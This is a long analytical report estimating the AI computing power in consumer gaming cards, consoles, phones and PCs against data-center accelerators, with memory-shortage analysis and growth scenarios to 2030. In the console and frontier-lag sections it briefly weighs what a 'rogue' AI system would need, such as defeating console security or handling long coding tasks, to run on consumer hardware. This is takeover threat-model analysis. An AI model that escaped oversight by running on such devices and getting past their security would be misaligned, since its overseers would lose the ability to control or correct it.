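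| Card | Released | Arithmetic (teraflops) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | 2018 | 54 | 616 | 11 |
| RTX 3090 | 2020 | 71 | 936 | 24 |
| RTX 4090 | 2022 | 165 | 1,008 | 24 |
| RTX 5090 | 2025 | 210 | 1,792 | 32 |
| RTX 2070 | 2018 | 30 | 448 | 8 |
| RTX 3070 | 2020 | 41 | 448 | 8 |
| RTX 4070 | 2023 | 58 | 504 | 12 |
| RTX 5070 | 2025 | 62 | 672 | 12 |

Yearly growth is the total growth factor raised to the power of one over the number of years, minus one. For the top cards, arithmetic speed grew 3.9-fold in 6.3 years, or 24% a year. Memory bandwidth and memory capacity each grew 2.9-fold, or 18% a year. The mid-range cards improved more slowly, by 12% a year in arithmetic speed and about 7% a year in memory bandwidth and capacity.

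Memory has therefore grown more slowly than arithmetic in both classes. The 18% rate for the top cards overstates the growth, because part of the jump from 11 GB to 24 GB came from the RTX 3090 replacing the more expensive Titan line as well as the RTX 2080 Ti. The Titan RTX already had 24 GB in 2018, at $2,499. Measured from that card, the most memory on a consumer card has grown by only about 5% a year.

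Prices also explain much of the difference between the two classes. The top card's starting price doubled from $999 to $1,999, while the mid-range card's rose from $499 to $549. Arithmetic performance per dollar roughly doubled in both classes, so the mid-range trend better predicts what the typical household will own, unless people keep spending more on cards.

Memory limits the size of the models a card can hold, and it has grown slowly. Suppose a card needs 3 GB for the cache and other software, and a model takes 0.54 bytes per parameter, a typical value for 4-bit formats. An RTX 2070 can then hold about 9 billion parameters and an RTX 5070 about 17 billion, an increase of 10% a year. Puri found that the model size needed for a fixed score fell much faster, by a factor of ten each year. If consumer cards run much better models in 2028 than they do today, the main reason will be that models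 of a given size have improved.

Nvidia could put more memory on its gaming cards. Its RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card with the same chip design as the RTX 5090, has 96 GB and costs several times as much. Companies will pay far more than gamers for memory, so Nvidia has a strong incentive to keep the two markets separate.

### AMD, Intel and game consoles

AMD and Intel offer more memory for the price than Nvidia but sell far fewer cards. AMD's RX 9070 XT launched at $599 with 16 GB. Intel's Arc B580 launched at $249 with 12 GB, the same amount of memory as Nvidia's RTX 5070.

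The RX 9070 XT also shows a weakness of the arithmetic measure. AMD rates it at 195 dense 16-bit teraflops, and unlike Nvidia's gaming cards, it doesn't slow down when it keeps running totals in 32 bits. That rating nearly matches the RTX 5090's, but the card has only 640 GB per second of memory bandwidth, 36% of the 5090's, and AMD's AI software is usually less well tuned. The card is in 1.68% of Steam computers, and counting it at AMD's full rating would raise the total for all cards by about 5%.

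Game consoles contain similar chips. Sony has sold more than 80 million PlayStation 5 consoles, each with 16 GB of shared memory and a graphics processor that can do about 21 teraflops at 16 bits. At that precision, 80 million of them have about the same total throughput as 1.7 million H100s. But consoles run only software that the maker has approved, so a rogue system would first have to defeat Sony's security, and Sony could respond with an update. It seems right to list consoles separately from the main count.

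### The next generation

Nvidia hasn't announced its next gaming cards. As 3DMGame pointed out in September 2026, the company had given no product line, name or date for a consumer version of Rubin, its newest data-center design. What people call the RTX 60 series exists publicly only in leaks, and the leaks have changed several times:

- In mid-September, Andreadis (2026), in *New rumor suggests GeForce RTX 60 Series and RTX Rubin release date*, reported a rumor of a launch in the first half of 2027.
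- The same month, TechSpot's *Nvidia and AMD's next gaming GPUs could be delayed until 2028* relayed the opposite claim from a leaker called Kepler_L2, who said that most of AMD's next cards would slip too.
- On September 21, Ahmed (2026), in *Nvidia's next-gen RTX 60 GPUs might not be released until 2028*, covered a similar claim from a second leaker, Kopite7kimi, who had previously expected the cards in the second half of 2027.
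- Niederste-Berg, in *NVIDIA priorisiert KI-Rechenzentren*, reported that a cheaper RTX 6060 might not arrive until 2029.
- On December 1, Kopite7kimi turned "optimistic", according to Golberg (2026), in *RTX 60*, because Nvidia had reportedly begun to set schedules. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 60 "Rubin" Plans Reportedly Take Shape* covers the same leak and notes Kopite7kimi's strong record on Nvidia products.

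The September claims provide little independent confirmation because leakers may share sources. Still, a 2028 release fits Nvidia's incentives, since it earns more from data-center chips, which need the same factories and memory suppliers as its gaming cards. It also fits the history of the RTX 50 Super cards, a planned refresh of the current generation. Kopite7kimi leaked their specifications, but their release was delayed, and Judd now says they appear to have been canceled.

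The amount of memory on the next cards is still a guess, but the design of the current ones narrows the possibilities. Each memory chip uses a 32-bit connection, so the RTX 5090's 512-bit connection takes 16 chips, which at 2 GB each make 32 GB. Chips with 3 GB already exist, and 16 of them would make 48 GB, enough for a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits with room for a long text. The RTX 5070 has six memory chips, so the same change would raise its memory from 12 GB to 18 GB. Nvidia might well keep the old sizes during a memory shortage.

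A long gap between generations would slow the growth of the whole pool. If new cards average 70 teraflops and nothing better comes out before 2028, the average card in use can rise from 51 teraflops to at most 70, a gain of 37%, however many people upgrade. If owners replace a fifth of all cards each year, the first year's gain is about 7% if the replaced cards are random and 17% if they are mostly old ones like the RTX 3060. Later gains are smaller because fewer old cards remain.

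The total arithmetic capacity of gaming cards will probably grow by 5–15% a year through 2028 if the number of cards stays about the same. After that, a new generation could return growth to the mid-range trend of 12% or somewhat above it. An early launch in 2027 would have a limited effect on the forecast because new cards take years to spread. The RTX 5070 went on sale in March 2025, and by that November it was in only 2.23% of Steam computers, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5070 Is Now More Popular Than RTX 4070*.

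### How soon frontier performance reaches one card

A gaming card's arithmetic speed and memory don't show how capable a system running on it could be. Epoch AI's estimate of a 6-to-12-month lag is the best available, and its method indicates how far to trust it.

Epoch AI first worked out the largest model that fits on a top gaming card by adding up the memory needed for the weights at 4 bits, a cache for about 8,000 tokens, and about 2 GB of overhead. The limits were about 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. Epoch AI then fitted a straight line over time to the scores of the best open-weight models below these limits, and another to the scores of the best models of any kind. The lag is the average horizontal distance between the two lines.

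| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro, questions from many subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena, ratings by users who compare answers | 12.4 months |

For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024. About seven months later, in July 2025, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, which fits on an RTX 5090, scored 74%.

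The four measures are not fully independent, because the combined index includes the two sets of exam questions. The only measure that reflects users' preferences gives by far the longest lag. On that measure, small models were improving by 125 points a year, compared with 80 for the frontier. If both trends continued, small models would catch up within two years of August 2025. But the frontier includes every model, so small models can never pass it, and the two trends cannot both continue indefinitely.

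Epoch AI's size limits are probably too low for newer models. Epoch AI assumes a 6.6 GB cache, but newer designs store much less per token. Llama 3 70B, which is too big for either card, would need only about 1.3 GB for the same text at the same precision. Epoch AI also treats a "32 GB" card as holding 32 billion bytes, when it holds about 34 billion. Correcting both assumptions raises the RTX 5090's limit from 40 billion to about 57 billion parameters. This might shorten the measured lag a little, though few strong models fall in that range.

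Tuning models to public benchmarks biases the estimate in the other direction and seems more important. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models of all sizes were 4–6 months behind on public tests but 8–10 months behind on private ones. If small models are also about four months further behind on private tests, the lag for a single card is closer to 10 to 16 months.

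Epoch AI published the study in August 2025, and its later work on open-weight models doesn't update the figure for consumer cards. That work follows open models of any size, most of which need far more memory than a card has, so it doesn't show directly whether small models have kept up since 2025. The average lag for open models was about three months in October 2025, before it rose to the four months mentioned earlier. On a test of furniture assembly from photographs, the lag was about seven months.

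One forecast suggests they may have fallen further behind. In a 2026 talk about running AI on personal computers, Osman predicted that a model running on a single RTX 5090 would match GLM 5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in roughly 18 months. GLM 5.2 was some months behind the best closed models, so the total lag would be nearly two years. This is one speaker's guess, but it may be more relevant than the benchmark results if Osman had in mind long tasks that involve writing code and using tools. A rogue system would need to be good at such tasks, and small models that do well on exam questions can still lose track of a task that lasts for hours.

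## Measuring data-center growth and its claim on memory supply

By the end of 2025, companies had bought AI accelerators equal to about 21 million H100s. A year later the total is probably between 45 and 55 million. Accelerators and consumer devices get their memory from the same few manufacturers, so this growth also affects the amount and price of memory in phones, PCs and gaming cards.

### From company accounts to a count of chips

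Chip companies rarely say how many accelerators they sell, so Epoch AI works the numbers out from their finances. For Nvidia, the largest seller, the method has four steps:

1. Take the revenue that Nvidia reports from AI computing each quarter.
2. Divide it among chip models, using what Nvidia's executives say about the mix.
3. Divide each model's revenue by its estimated average price to get the number of chips.
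4. Convert that number into H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI estimates that the H100 and the similar H200 brought in about $126 billion in revenue through October 2025. At roughly $30,000 each, that comes to 4.2 million chips.

Shipment figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, offer a check on the result. He said that through October 2025, the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, outside China. Epoch AI's full model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. A Blackwell chip equals about 2.5 H100s, so the model's total is 10.7 million H100-equivalents. That is 8% below Huang's 11.6 million, a small gap for this kind of estimate.

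Epoch AI is most confident in its figures for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom and divides that by a price per chip, which it estimates from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon, it relies mainly on one disclosure of chip volumes, and for Huawei, on outside analysts. In most of its 90% ranges, the upper end is about twice the lower end.

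The quarterly sales that Epoch AI published in early 2026 add up to 16.5 million H100-equivalents from the start of 2022 through September 2025. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart that uses the same unit, implies another 4.5 million in the last quarter of 2025, for a total of 21 million.

### The total at the end of 2026

If quarterly sales kept growing 2.5-fold per year, companies bought about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026, bringing the total to 54 million.

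TPU shipments only partly fit the trend. Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second. If Google's market share was still 22%, as it was in late 2025, all designers together shipped 9.3 million in the third quarter, close to the 9.0 million that the trend predicts. But they shipped only 4.6 million in the second quarter, compared with a predicted 7.1 million.

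Nvidia's revenue fits the trend better. Its data-center sales averaged $43.8 billion a quarter from February through October 2025 and reached $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, roughly doubling in a year. Epoch AI finds that computing power per dollar grows 32% a year, doubling about every two and a half years. These two growth rates imply that the computing power Nvidia sells grew about 2.7-fold per year.

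Spending on data centers suggests a lower estimate. Recent accelerators draw around 500 watts per H100-equivalent, and a data center uses about twice as much power as its chips, so each H100-equivalent needs roughly a kilowatt. The 33 million sold in 2026 would then need 33 gigawatts (GW). *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a data-center campus costs $41 billion per gigawatt, and Epoch AI puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year. That would pay for about 24 GW, enough for 24 million H100-equivalents, which would bring the total to 45 million.

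The gap between 45 and 54 million may be partly real, because Epoch AI counts chips when suppliers deliver them, and some will sit unused for months until a building or power connection is ready.

### What the count leaves out

Epoch AI's total leaves out smaller chip designers, less powerful server cards such as Nvidia's L40, and gaming cards that AI companies buy for their own servers. It includes retired chips, but this matters little for now because so many of the chips are new. The total is based on advertised peak speeds. Li's index in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* accounts for memory and the links between chips, which is why Li's estimate of growth for AI agents is so much higher than the 2.6-fold rise in arithmetic capacity.

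Sales records also don't reliably show where chips end up. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) is based on known facilities instead of sales. Its dataset covers 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and includes their performance, hardware cost, power needs, owners and locations. Performance doubled every nine months, while cost and power needs doubled every year. The largest system in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion in hardware and needed 300 megawatts of power.

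Facility records can't produce a world total, because many facilities are unknown. Epoch AI estimates that its cluster data cover only 10–20% of global performance. But the records show who owns the chips and where they run, and the two methods' results for location can be compared. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* places about 75% of performance in the United States and 15% in China. A later Epoch AI estimate, based on customs records, puts the shares at 72% and about 10%.

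### Why the growth rates differ

Published growth rates range from 2.3-fold to 3.3-fold per year, mostly because they cover different things and different periods:

| What grows | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips | Since 2019 | 2.3-fold |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter | 2022–2025 | 3.3-fold |
| The same | Since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
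| Performance of AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 2.5-fold |
| Computing power of the largest data center | Since August 2024 | 3.3-fold |

The often-quoted seven-month doubling time comes from the 3.3-fold rate for quarterly sales. That rate is based on a single trend line through data that include the 2023 surge, so it overstates the recent pace, and the 2.5-fold rate is the better starting point for a forecast. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

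The matching 2.5-fold rate for supercomputers is partly a coincidence, since it covers a longer period and a small part of the world's hardware. The size of the largest data center is an even noisier measure, because one new building can set the record. The largest site's share of all H100-equivalents is steadier. Dividing the record sizes that Epoch AI lists by total chip sales puts that share at about 2.0% in September 2024 and 2.4% in June 2025, so the biggest projects have grown roughly as fast as the total.

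The total stock has been growing faster than quarterly sales because earlier sales were small. It tripled in 2025, from 6.9 million to 21 million H100-equivalents, and grew by a factor of 2.1 to 2.6 in 2026.

### More chips or faster chips

Most of the growth in 2025 came from better chips. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, the number of accelerators sold rose 20%, from 2.25 million to 2.70 million, while their combined computing power rose 2.9-fold. The average chip sold was therefore 2.4 times as powerful, mainly because Nvidia switched from H100s to Blackwell.

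Chip shipments can also grow faster than computing power per chip. Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while computing power per chip rose by about 20%.

Over longer periods, chip count and performance per chip have contributed about equally to growth. Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, a newsletter article on the supercomputer data, reports that the number of chips in leading systems grew 1.6-fold per year. Epoch AI finds the same rate for performance per chip since 2015. Together, these rates give 2.56-fold annual growth, almost exactly the overall trend.

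Gaming cards have improved much more slowly, with arithmetic speed rising 12% a year for mid-range cards and 24% for top ones. Price explains part of the difference. Nvidia's flagship accelerator cost six times as much in 2022 as in 2016. Data-center operators paid that because the newer chip did far more work per dollar, but few households would pay six times as much for a graphics card.

Faster chips don't reduce the demand for memory. A B300, the later version of Blackwell, has about 280 GB of memory, 3.5 times as much as an H100, but only 2.5 times the arithmetic speed. Each unit of computing power on a B300 therefore comes with about 40% more memory than on an H100.

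### Power, packaging and money

Data-center computing power probably can't keep growing 2.5-fold per year until 2030. The accelerators sold through September 2025 can draw about 11 GW, so the data centers that hold them need around 22 GW. Chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, but at that rate of growth, electricity use would still rise by nearly 80% a year.

Van Nieuwerburgh expects developers to complete 183 GW of AI data centers in the United States by 2032, with investment averaging 3.6% of GDP per year, a larger share than the country spent on building its railroads. If the United States had about 16 GW in late 2025, or 72% of the world total, its power capacity would grow by a little over 40% each year. If efficiency also improved by 40% each year, computing power would double annually. Sustaining 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power through 2032 would take about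 930 GW, nearly twice the country's average electricity use today.

Packaging is a nearer limit. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI chips, mounts the processor and its memory side by side on a shared base in a process called CoWoS. Analyst figures that Epoch AI collected put TSMC's capacity at about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 37,500 a year later, 70,000 at the end of 2025 and 100,000 at the end of 2026. Yearly growth has dropped from 2.6-fold to 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold. If computing power per chip rises 1.6-fold and packages stay the same size, packaging would allow total computing power to grow about 2.3-fold. But packages have been getting bigger, so the real limit is lower.

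Financing may be the hardest limit on data-center growth. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent about $97 billion on capital investment in 2020 and over $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh forecasts that the total will pass $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page placed the crossover in the third quarter of 2026. The companies are filling the gap with leases, joint ventures and private loans, which spreads the risk to investors who may know little about how quickly chips lose value.

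Since computing power per dollar improves by about 32% a year, 2.5-fold annual growth requires spending to rise 1.9-fold each year. Starting from $800 billion in 2026, the five companies would have to spend $1.5 trillion in 2027 and $2.9 trillion in 2028. Van Nieuwerburgh's projected investment for the whole American buildout averages $1.3 trillion a year. These figures fit annual growth near 2-fold by the end of the decade much better than 2.5-fold growth.

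The fourth limit is memory. Epoch AI judges that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was perhaps the tightest constraint on accelerator production in late 2025. Of the limits, it also affects consumer devices most directly.

### How HBM displaces ordinary memory

HBM and the memory in phones and PCs are both forms of DRAM, the fast working memory a computer uses while it runs. Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make most of both kinds from the same type of silicon wafer. To make HBM, they stack several memory chips and connect them with thousands of vertical wires. The wires take up space on each chip, and a single bad layer can ruin a stack, so HBM uses more silicon per gigabyte than ordinary memory. Micron said in 2024 that its current HBM used about three times as much.

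Suppose a factory can make 100 million GB of ordinary memory a month. If it switches 30% of its wafers to HBM, it will make 70 million GB of ordinary memory and 10 million GB of HBM. Consumers lose three gigabytes for every one that data centers gain until somebody builds more capacity, and a new memory factory takes years to build.

Spending on HBM gives a rough estimate of how much silicon it uses. Buyers worldwide spent about $35 billion on HBM in 2025, nearly twice as much as in 2024. At $15 per gigabyte, the middle of Epoch AI's price range, that bought about 2.3 billion GB, which used as much silicon as 7 billion GB of ordinary memory. If the average new phone had 8 GB and the average new PC had 16 GB, all the phones and PCs sold that year contained about 14.5 billion GB. On these assumptions, HBM used about half as much silicon as the memory in all new phones and PCs.

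AI servers also need a lot of ordinary memory. Nvidia's racks of 72 Blackwell accelerators have one main processor for every two accelerators, and each processor has up to 480 GB of the low-power memory used in phones. That adds up to as much as about 17,000 GB per rack, enough for more than 2,000 phones with 8 GB each.

*Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More* (Faisal, 2026) reports an IDC estimate that AI orders and multiyear supply agreements now take up about half of the world's capacity for DRAM and flash storage. *AI Could Wipe Out Budget Smartphones In 2027* (Sohail, 2026) cites a forecast that AI hardware will take more than 60% of DRAM supply in 2027.

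### How the shortage reached consumers

Quarterly sales of high-bandwidth memory rose from $2.5 billion in early 2024 to $11.2 billion in late 2025. During 2025, AI demand also pushed up memory prices for phones, cars and game consoles. By December, a Micron executive was calling the gap between supply and demand the worst in 25 years.

Memory makers then moved toward long-term contracts. In July 2026, Samsung told investors that it was moving 60–70% of its memory capacity into binding multiyear contracts (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*). These contracts protect Samsung if demand falls, as well as the large customers who sign them. Everyone else has to compete for the remaining 30–40%, so small phone and PC brands are likely to suffer most.

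Device makers have cut both sales forecasts and specifications. Wang (2026), in *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%*, reports a steeper fall in phone processor shipments than the 14% fall IDC expects for phones. Manufacturers may be using up chips they already have, which would make processor orders fall first. The memory shortage has also reduced the memory in some new phones and raised the price of the DGX Spark. It probably also led to the apparent cancellation of Nvidia's RTX 50 Super cards.

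IDC's phone forecast suggests that limited supply is the main cause of the fall in phone sales. Gangwar reports that IDC expects the average phone to cost $682 in 2027, up 16.5%. Together with IDC's earlier figures, this implies an average of about $455 in 2025 and $585 in 2026. Buyers would spend around $650 billion on 953 million phones in 2027, compared with $578 billion on 1.27 billion phones in 2025. A drop in demand alone should have lowered prices and total spending along with sales.

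The evidence for PCs is less clear. Many people bought early to avoid price increases, so part of the drop in late 2026 would have happened even if memory supply had recovered. Early buying probably also lifted graphics-card sales in the first half of the year.

Data-center growth seems to be slowing the growth of the consumer pool, but the loss of useful computing power is smaller than the drop in sales because most of the lost sales are of cheap phones that could barely run a language model. The larger effect may be on memory per device, which limits the models a device can hold.

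Shifting memory from cheap phones to data centers may raise the world's total AI computing power. IDC expects 317 million fewer phones to ship in 2027 than in 2025. If each missing phone would have had 4 GB of memory, that memory would have used as much silicon as about 420 million GB of HBM, enough for 1.5 million B300s. Those B300s would equal 3.8 million H100s in computing power. Even if every missing phone had matched the Xiaomi 15, an expensive model, together they would have equaled at most 2.6 million H100s. The calculation assumes that nothing else limits accelerator production, which isn't true, but it shows why memory makers can earn more from data centers for the same silicon.

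### When supply might recover

Forecasts from the second half of 2026 range from a much smaller shortage in 2027 to one that lasts through 2028. The consultancy Sigmaintell made the most optimistic forecast (Chiang, 2026, *Sigmaintell*), and the research firm TrendForce made a fairly hopeful one (Morales, 2026, *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*).

| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Expectation | Reported by |
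|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | July | Shortage gets worse in 2027 and lasts through 2028 | Chen |
| Sigmaintell | September | Gap narrows significantly in 2027, possible downturn in 2029 | Chiang |
| TrendForce | November | Prices stabilize in 2027 and fall in 2028 | Morales |
| IDC | December | No relief until late 2028 | Faisal |

The TrendForce and IDC forecasts conflict less than they seem to. TrendForce forecasts the contract prices that manufacturers pay for memory, while IDC focuses on people who buy phones and PCs. Manufacturers buy memory months before they sell the devices that contain it, and they have little reason to cut prices before their competitors do. If contract prices start falling in early 2028, shoppers might well not see lower prices until late that year.

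Samsung's forecast deserves some skepticism because Samsung was asking customers to sign long contracts, and customers who expect a long shortage are more likely to sign them. But Samsung knows its order book and factory plans better than any outside analyst does.

TrendForce expects contract prices for every type of DRAM to start falling in the first quarter of 2028, according to *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site すまほん!!. The forecast depends on slower growth in server shipments, which would allow growing supply to ease the shortage. If data centers keep expanding at the recent rate, consumers could wait longer for prices to fall.

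### What data centers give back

Data-center development also helps consumer hardware, though most of the benefits arrive later. Nvidia introduced its circuits for matrix multiplication in a data-center chip, the V100, in 2017 and added them to gaming cards in 2018. Support for 4-bit arithmetic reached both kinds of chip within a few months of each other, in late 2024 and early 2025. Nvidia would probably have spent less developing either feature without the much larger data-center market.

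High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has moved out of consumer graphics cards and into data-center accelerators. AMD sold gaming cards with HBM from 2015 to 2019. The last, the $699 Radeon VII, had 16 GB of memory and slightly more bandwidth than the RTX 4090 that Nvidia released three years later. AMD then returned to ordinary graphics memory, which is cheaper. HBM is now too valuable in accelerators for any company to put it in a $700 gaming card.

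Used accelerators could eventually reach homes, but there aren't many yet. Epoch AI found that companies stop training frontier models on a chip design about four years after its release, and that older generations fall to less than half of Nvidia's total computing power at around the same age. Those chips can still run models that answer users' questions. Epoch AI also found that demand for AI-generated text is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, which gives owners a good reason to keep old chips running.

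Nvidia sold about a million chips of the A100's generation, the one before the H100's, from the start of 2022 until sales ended. Together they have the computing power of about 320,000 H100s. If all of them ended up in private homes, they would add less than 4% to the computing power of gaming cards.

The H100s could matter more because of their memory. Companies had bought about 4.3 million H100s and H200s by September 2025. If a tenth of those reached private owners by 2030, the 430,000 chips would have only about 5% of the combined arithmetic speed of today's gaming cards. But each chip has at least 80 GB of fast memory, enough to hold a model with about 140 billion parameters at 4 bits per parameter, which is too large for any gaming card.

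However, most of these chips won't fit in an ordinary PC. Many H100s sit on boards designed for servers with eight chips, and even the version that plugs into a desktop has no built-in fan. Blackwell chips will be harder to reuse, because Nvidia sells most of them in racks of 72. Hobbyists have built adapters for older server chips, but they are unlikely to run a used rack at home, because it draws more than 100 kilowatts.

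A memory glut could help consumers far more than used accelerators could. Memory makers are expanding their factories to meet AI demand, and a factory that makes HBM can also make ordinary DRAM. If investors stop financing data centers just as that capacity opens, each gigabyte of unsold HBM would free silicon for about three gigabytes of phone or PC memory. The possible downturn Sigmaintell describes for 2029 would come at about that time. Phones with 16 GB and laptops with 32 GB could then become common within a few years, while data-center growth slowed.

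## Projecting both pools and comparing their growth

At the end of 2026, AI-capable consumer devices have roughly the arithmetic speed of 18 million H100s, and the accelerators that companies have bought for data centers have the speed of about 50 million. Consumer devices therefore account for about 26% of the total. In the scenarios below, their share falls to between 2% and 14% by 2030, even though the consumer pool roughly doubles or more.

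These totals assume that every device runs at full speed all day, which flatters phones and laptops far more than servers.

### How quickly a share can shrink

Suppose the two pools start equal, the consumer pool grows 30% a year, and the data-center pool grows 3.3-fold a year, Epoch AI's older estimate of the trend since 2022. The consumer pool then doubles in about 2.6 years and the data-center pool in about seven months.

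The consumer pool grows by a factor of 1.3 each year and the data-center pool by a factor of 3.3, so the ratio of consumer to data-center computing falls each year to 0.39 times its previous value. The consumer share of the total falls from 50% to 28% after one year and 13% after two, even though the consumer pool grows by 69% over those two years.

The projected share depends heavily on the data-center growth rate. At the more recent rate of 2.5-fold, the share after two years is 21%. The older trend had a 90% range of 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold, which gives a share of between 24% and 33% after one year.

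### The model

Both pools use the installed-base formula from the PC count, with performance added:

pool = sum over past years of (units sold × performance per unit × share still in use)

If sales and performance per unit each grow at a steady rate, and people keep devices equally long, then every term in the sum is larger a year later by the same factor. The whole pool grows by that factor too:

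yearly growth = (1 + sales growth) × (1 + performance growth) − 1

With sales rising 3% a year and chips improving 15%, the pool grows 18%.

Phones illustrate why real pools take years to settle into this pattern. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists shipments of 1.14 to 1.35 billion phones a year from 2020 to 2024. The model adds IDC's figures for 2025 to 2028 and assumes 3% growth after that. It also assumes that 95% of phones are still in use after one year, then 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% and 5%, which gives an average life of four years. New phones improve by 15% a year.

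On these assumptions, the phone pool's arithmetic speed grows 7% in 2027, 10% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 14% in 2030. Growth stays below 18% because the weak sales of 2026 and 2027 affect the pool for years. The number of phones in use falls by 14% between 2026 and 2030, but their combined speed rises by 51%.

The combined speed of laptops initially grows faster than the long-run rate because the number of PCs with an NPU is still rising quickly. Growth then slows toward that rate, from 47% in 2027 to 35% in 2030.

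In data centers, by contrast, sales grow so fast that older chips make up little of the total. When sales rise 2.5-fold each year, the latest year's chips make up 60% of the total, and chips more than four years old make up less than 3%. Epoch AI estimates that a data-center chip typically lasts three to six years, and at this growth rate any lifespan in that range gives nearly the same total.

### Where the two pools stand

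Most of the starting figures come from the counts of each class of device, but those for phones need further assumptions. Sales of 700–800 million phones a year at $200 or more, with a four-year life, imply about 3 billion such phones in use. The model assumes that half of them have at least 8 GB of memory. It also assumes that this half are on average half as fast as the Xiaomi 15 and have an average of 40 GB per second of memory bandwidth and 10 GB of memory.

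For PCs with an NPU, the model assumes 100 GB per second of memory bandwidth, 16 GB of memory, and 15 teraflops for a machine sold in 2026, with fewer teraflops for older ones. Gaming cards average about 500 GB per second of bandwidth and 11.5 GB of memory.

For data centers, Epoch AI reports that the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a total bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second. That equals the bandwidth of 21 million H100s, and the arithmetic total for the end of 2025 was also 21 million H100s. Blackwell chips have about 2.4 times an H100's bandwidth and 2.5 times its arithmetic speed, so the two totals, measured in H100s, should have stayed close through 2026.

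Epoch AI's sales data give the number of chips sold of each model. Multiplying those numbers by each model's memory yields about 1.9 billion GB of data-center memory through the autumn of 2025. That is 1.35 H100s' worth of memory for every H100's worth of arithmetic. The newer chips raise this ratio slightly.

The table gives each pool at the end of 2026 in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Class | Devices | Arithmetic | Bandwidth | Memory |
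|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones with at least 8 GB | 1.5 billion | 6.1 | 18 | 188 |
| PCs with an NPU | 218 million | 2.9 | 6.5 | 44 |
| Desktops with large unified memory | 1 million | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Gaming cards with at least 8 GB | 170 million | 8.7 | 25 | 24 |
| All consumer devices | | 18 | 50 | 257 |
| Data centers | | 50 | 49 | 69 |
| Consumer share | | 26% | 51% | 79% |

Data centers have nearly three times the arithmetic speed of consumer devices and about the same bandwidth, but consumer devices have almost four times as much memory. The memory comparison is the least useful, since nearly three quarters of the consumer total is in phones that can't combine it.

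The consumer figures are rough. The phone estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, and the PC and gaming card counts overlap because some gaming laptops have an NPU. Data centers also run fewer chips than companies have bought. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation took one quarter, and 12 million if it took two. With a one-quarter delay, about 40 million would be running at the end of 2026, which works out to a consumer share of 31%.

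### Consumer growth to 2030

The next table extends each consumer class to 2030, in millions of H100-equivalents of arithmetic. For gaming cards, it uses 10% annual growth, the middle of the earlier forecast. For large-memory desktops, it adds 400,000 machines a year. For PCs, it uses 3% annual growth in total sales after 2028, and the share with an NPU keeps rising by 6.5 percentage points a year.

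| Class | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 6.1 | 7.2 | 9.2 | 11% |
| PCs with an NPU | 2.9 | 6.1 | 11.4 | 40% |
| Large unified-memory desktops | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 37% |
| Gaming cards | 8.7 | 10.5 | 12.7 | 10% |
| Total | 17.8 | 24.0 | 33.6 | 17% |

More than half of the increase comes from PCs, but some of that growth comes only from how the model counts them. It leaves out capable laptops without an NPU, so replacing one counts as adding a new machine rather than upgrading an old one. If the PC class grew only 15% a year, the consumer pool would grow 11% a year and reach 27 million in 2030 instead of 34 million.

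Large-memory desktops hardly affect the total, which gives them no credit for being able to hold the biggest open-weight models.

### Three scenarios

The scenarios all start with 50 million H100-equivalents in data centers, of which companies bought about 29 million in 2026. They also assume that each data-center chip works for five years.

In the first scenario, data-center sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI finds for the period since 2024. Companies would buy 1.1 billion H100-equivalents in 2030 alone, and the total in use would reach 1.9 billion.

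In the second scenario, spending on data-center chips stays at its 2026 level. Sales measured in H100-equivalents still grow, because each dollar buys about 32% more computing power every year. Epoch AI points out that the total can keep growing for years even if spending is flat. In this scenario, the total reaches about 270 million H100-equivalents in 2030.

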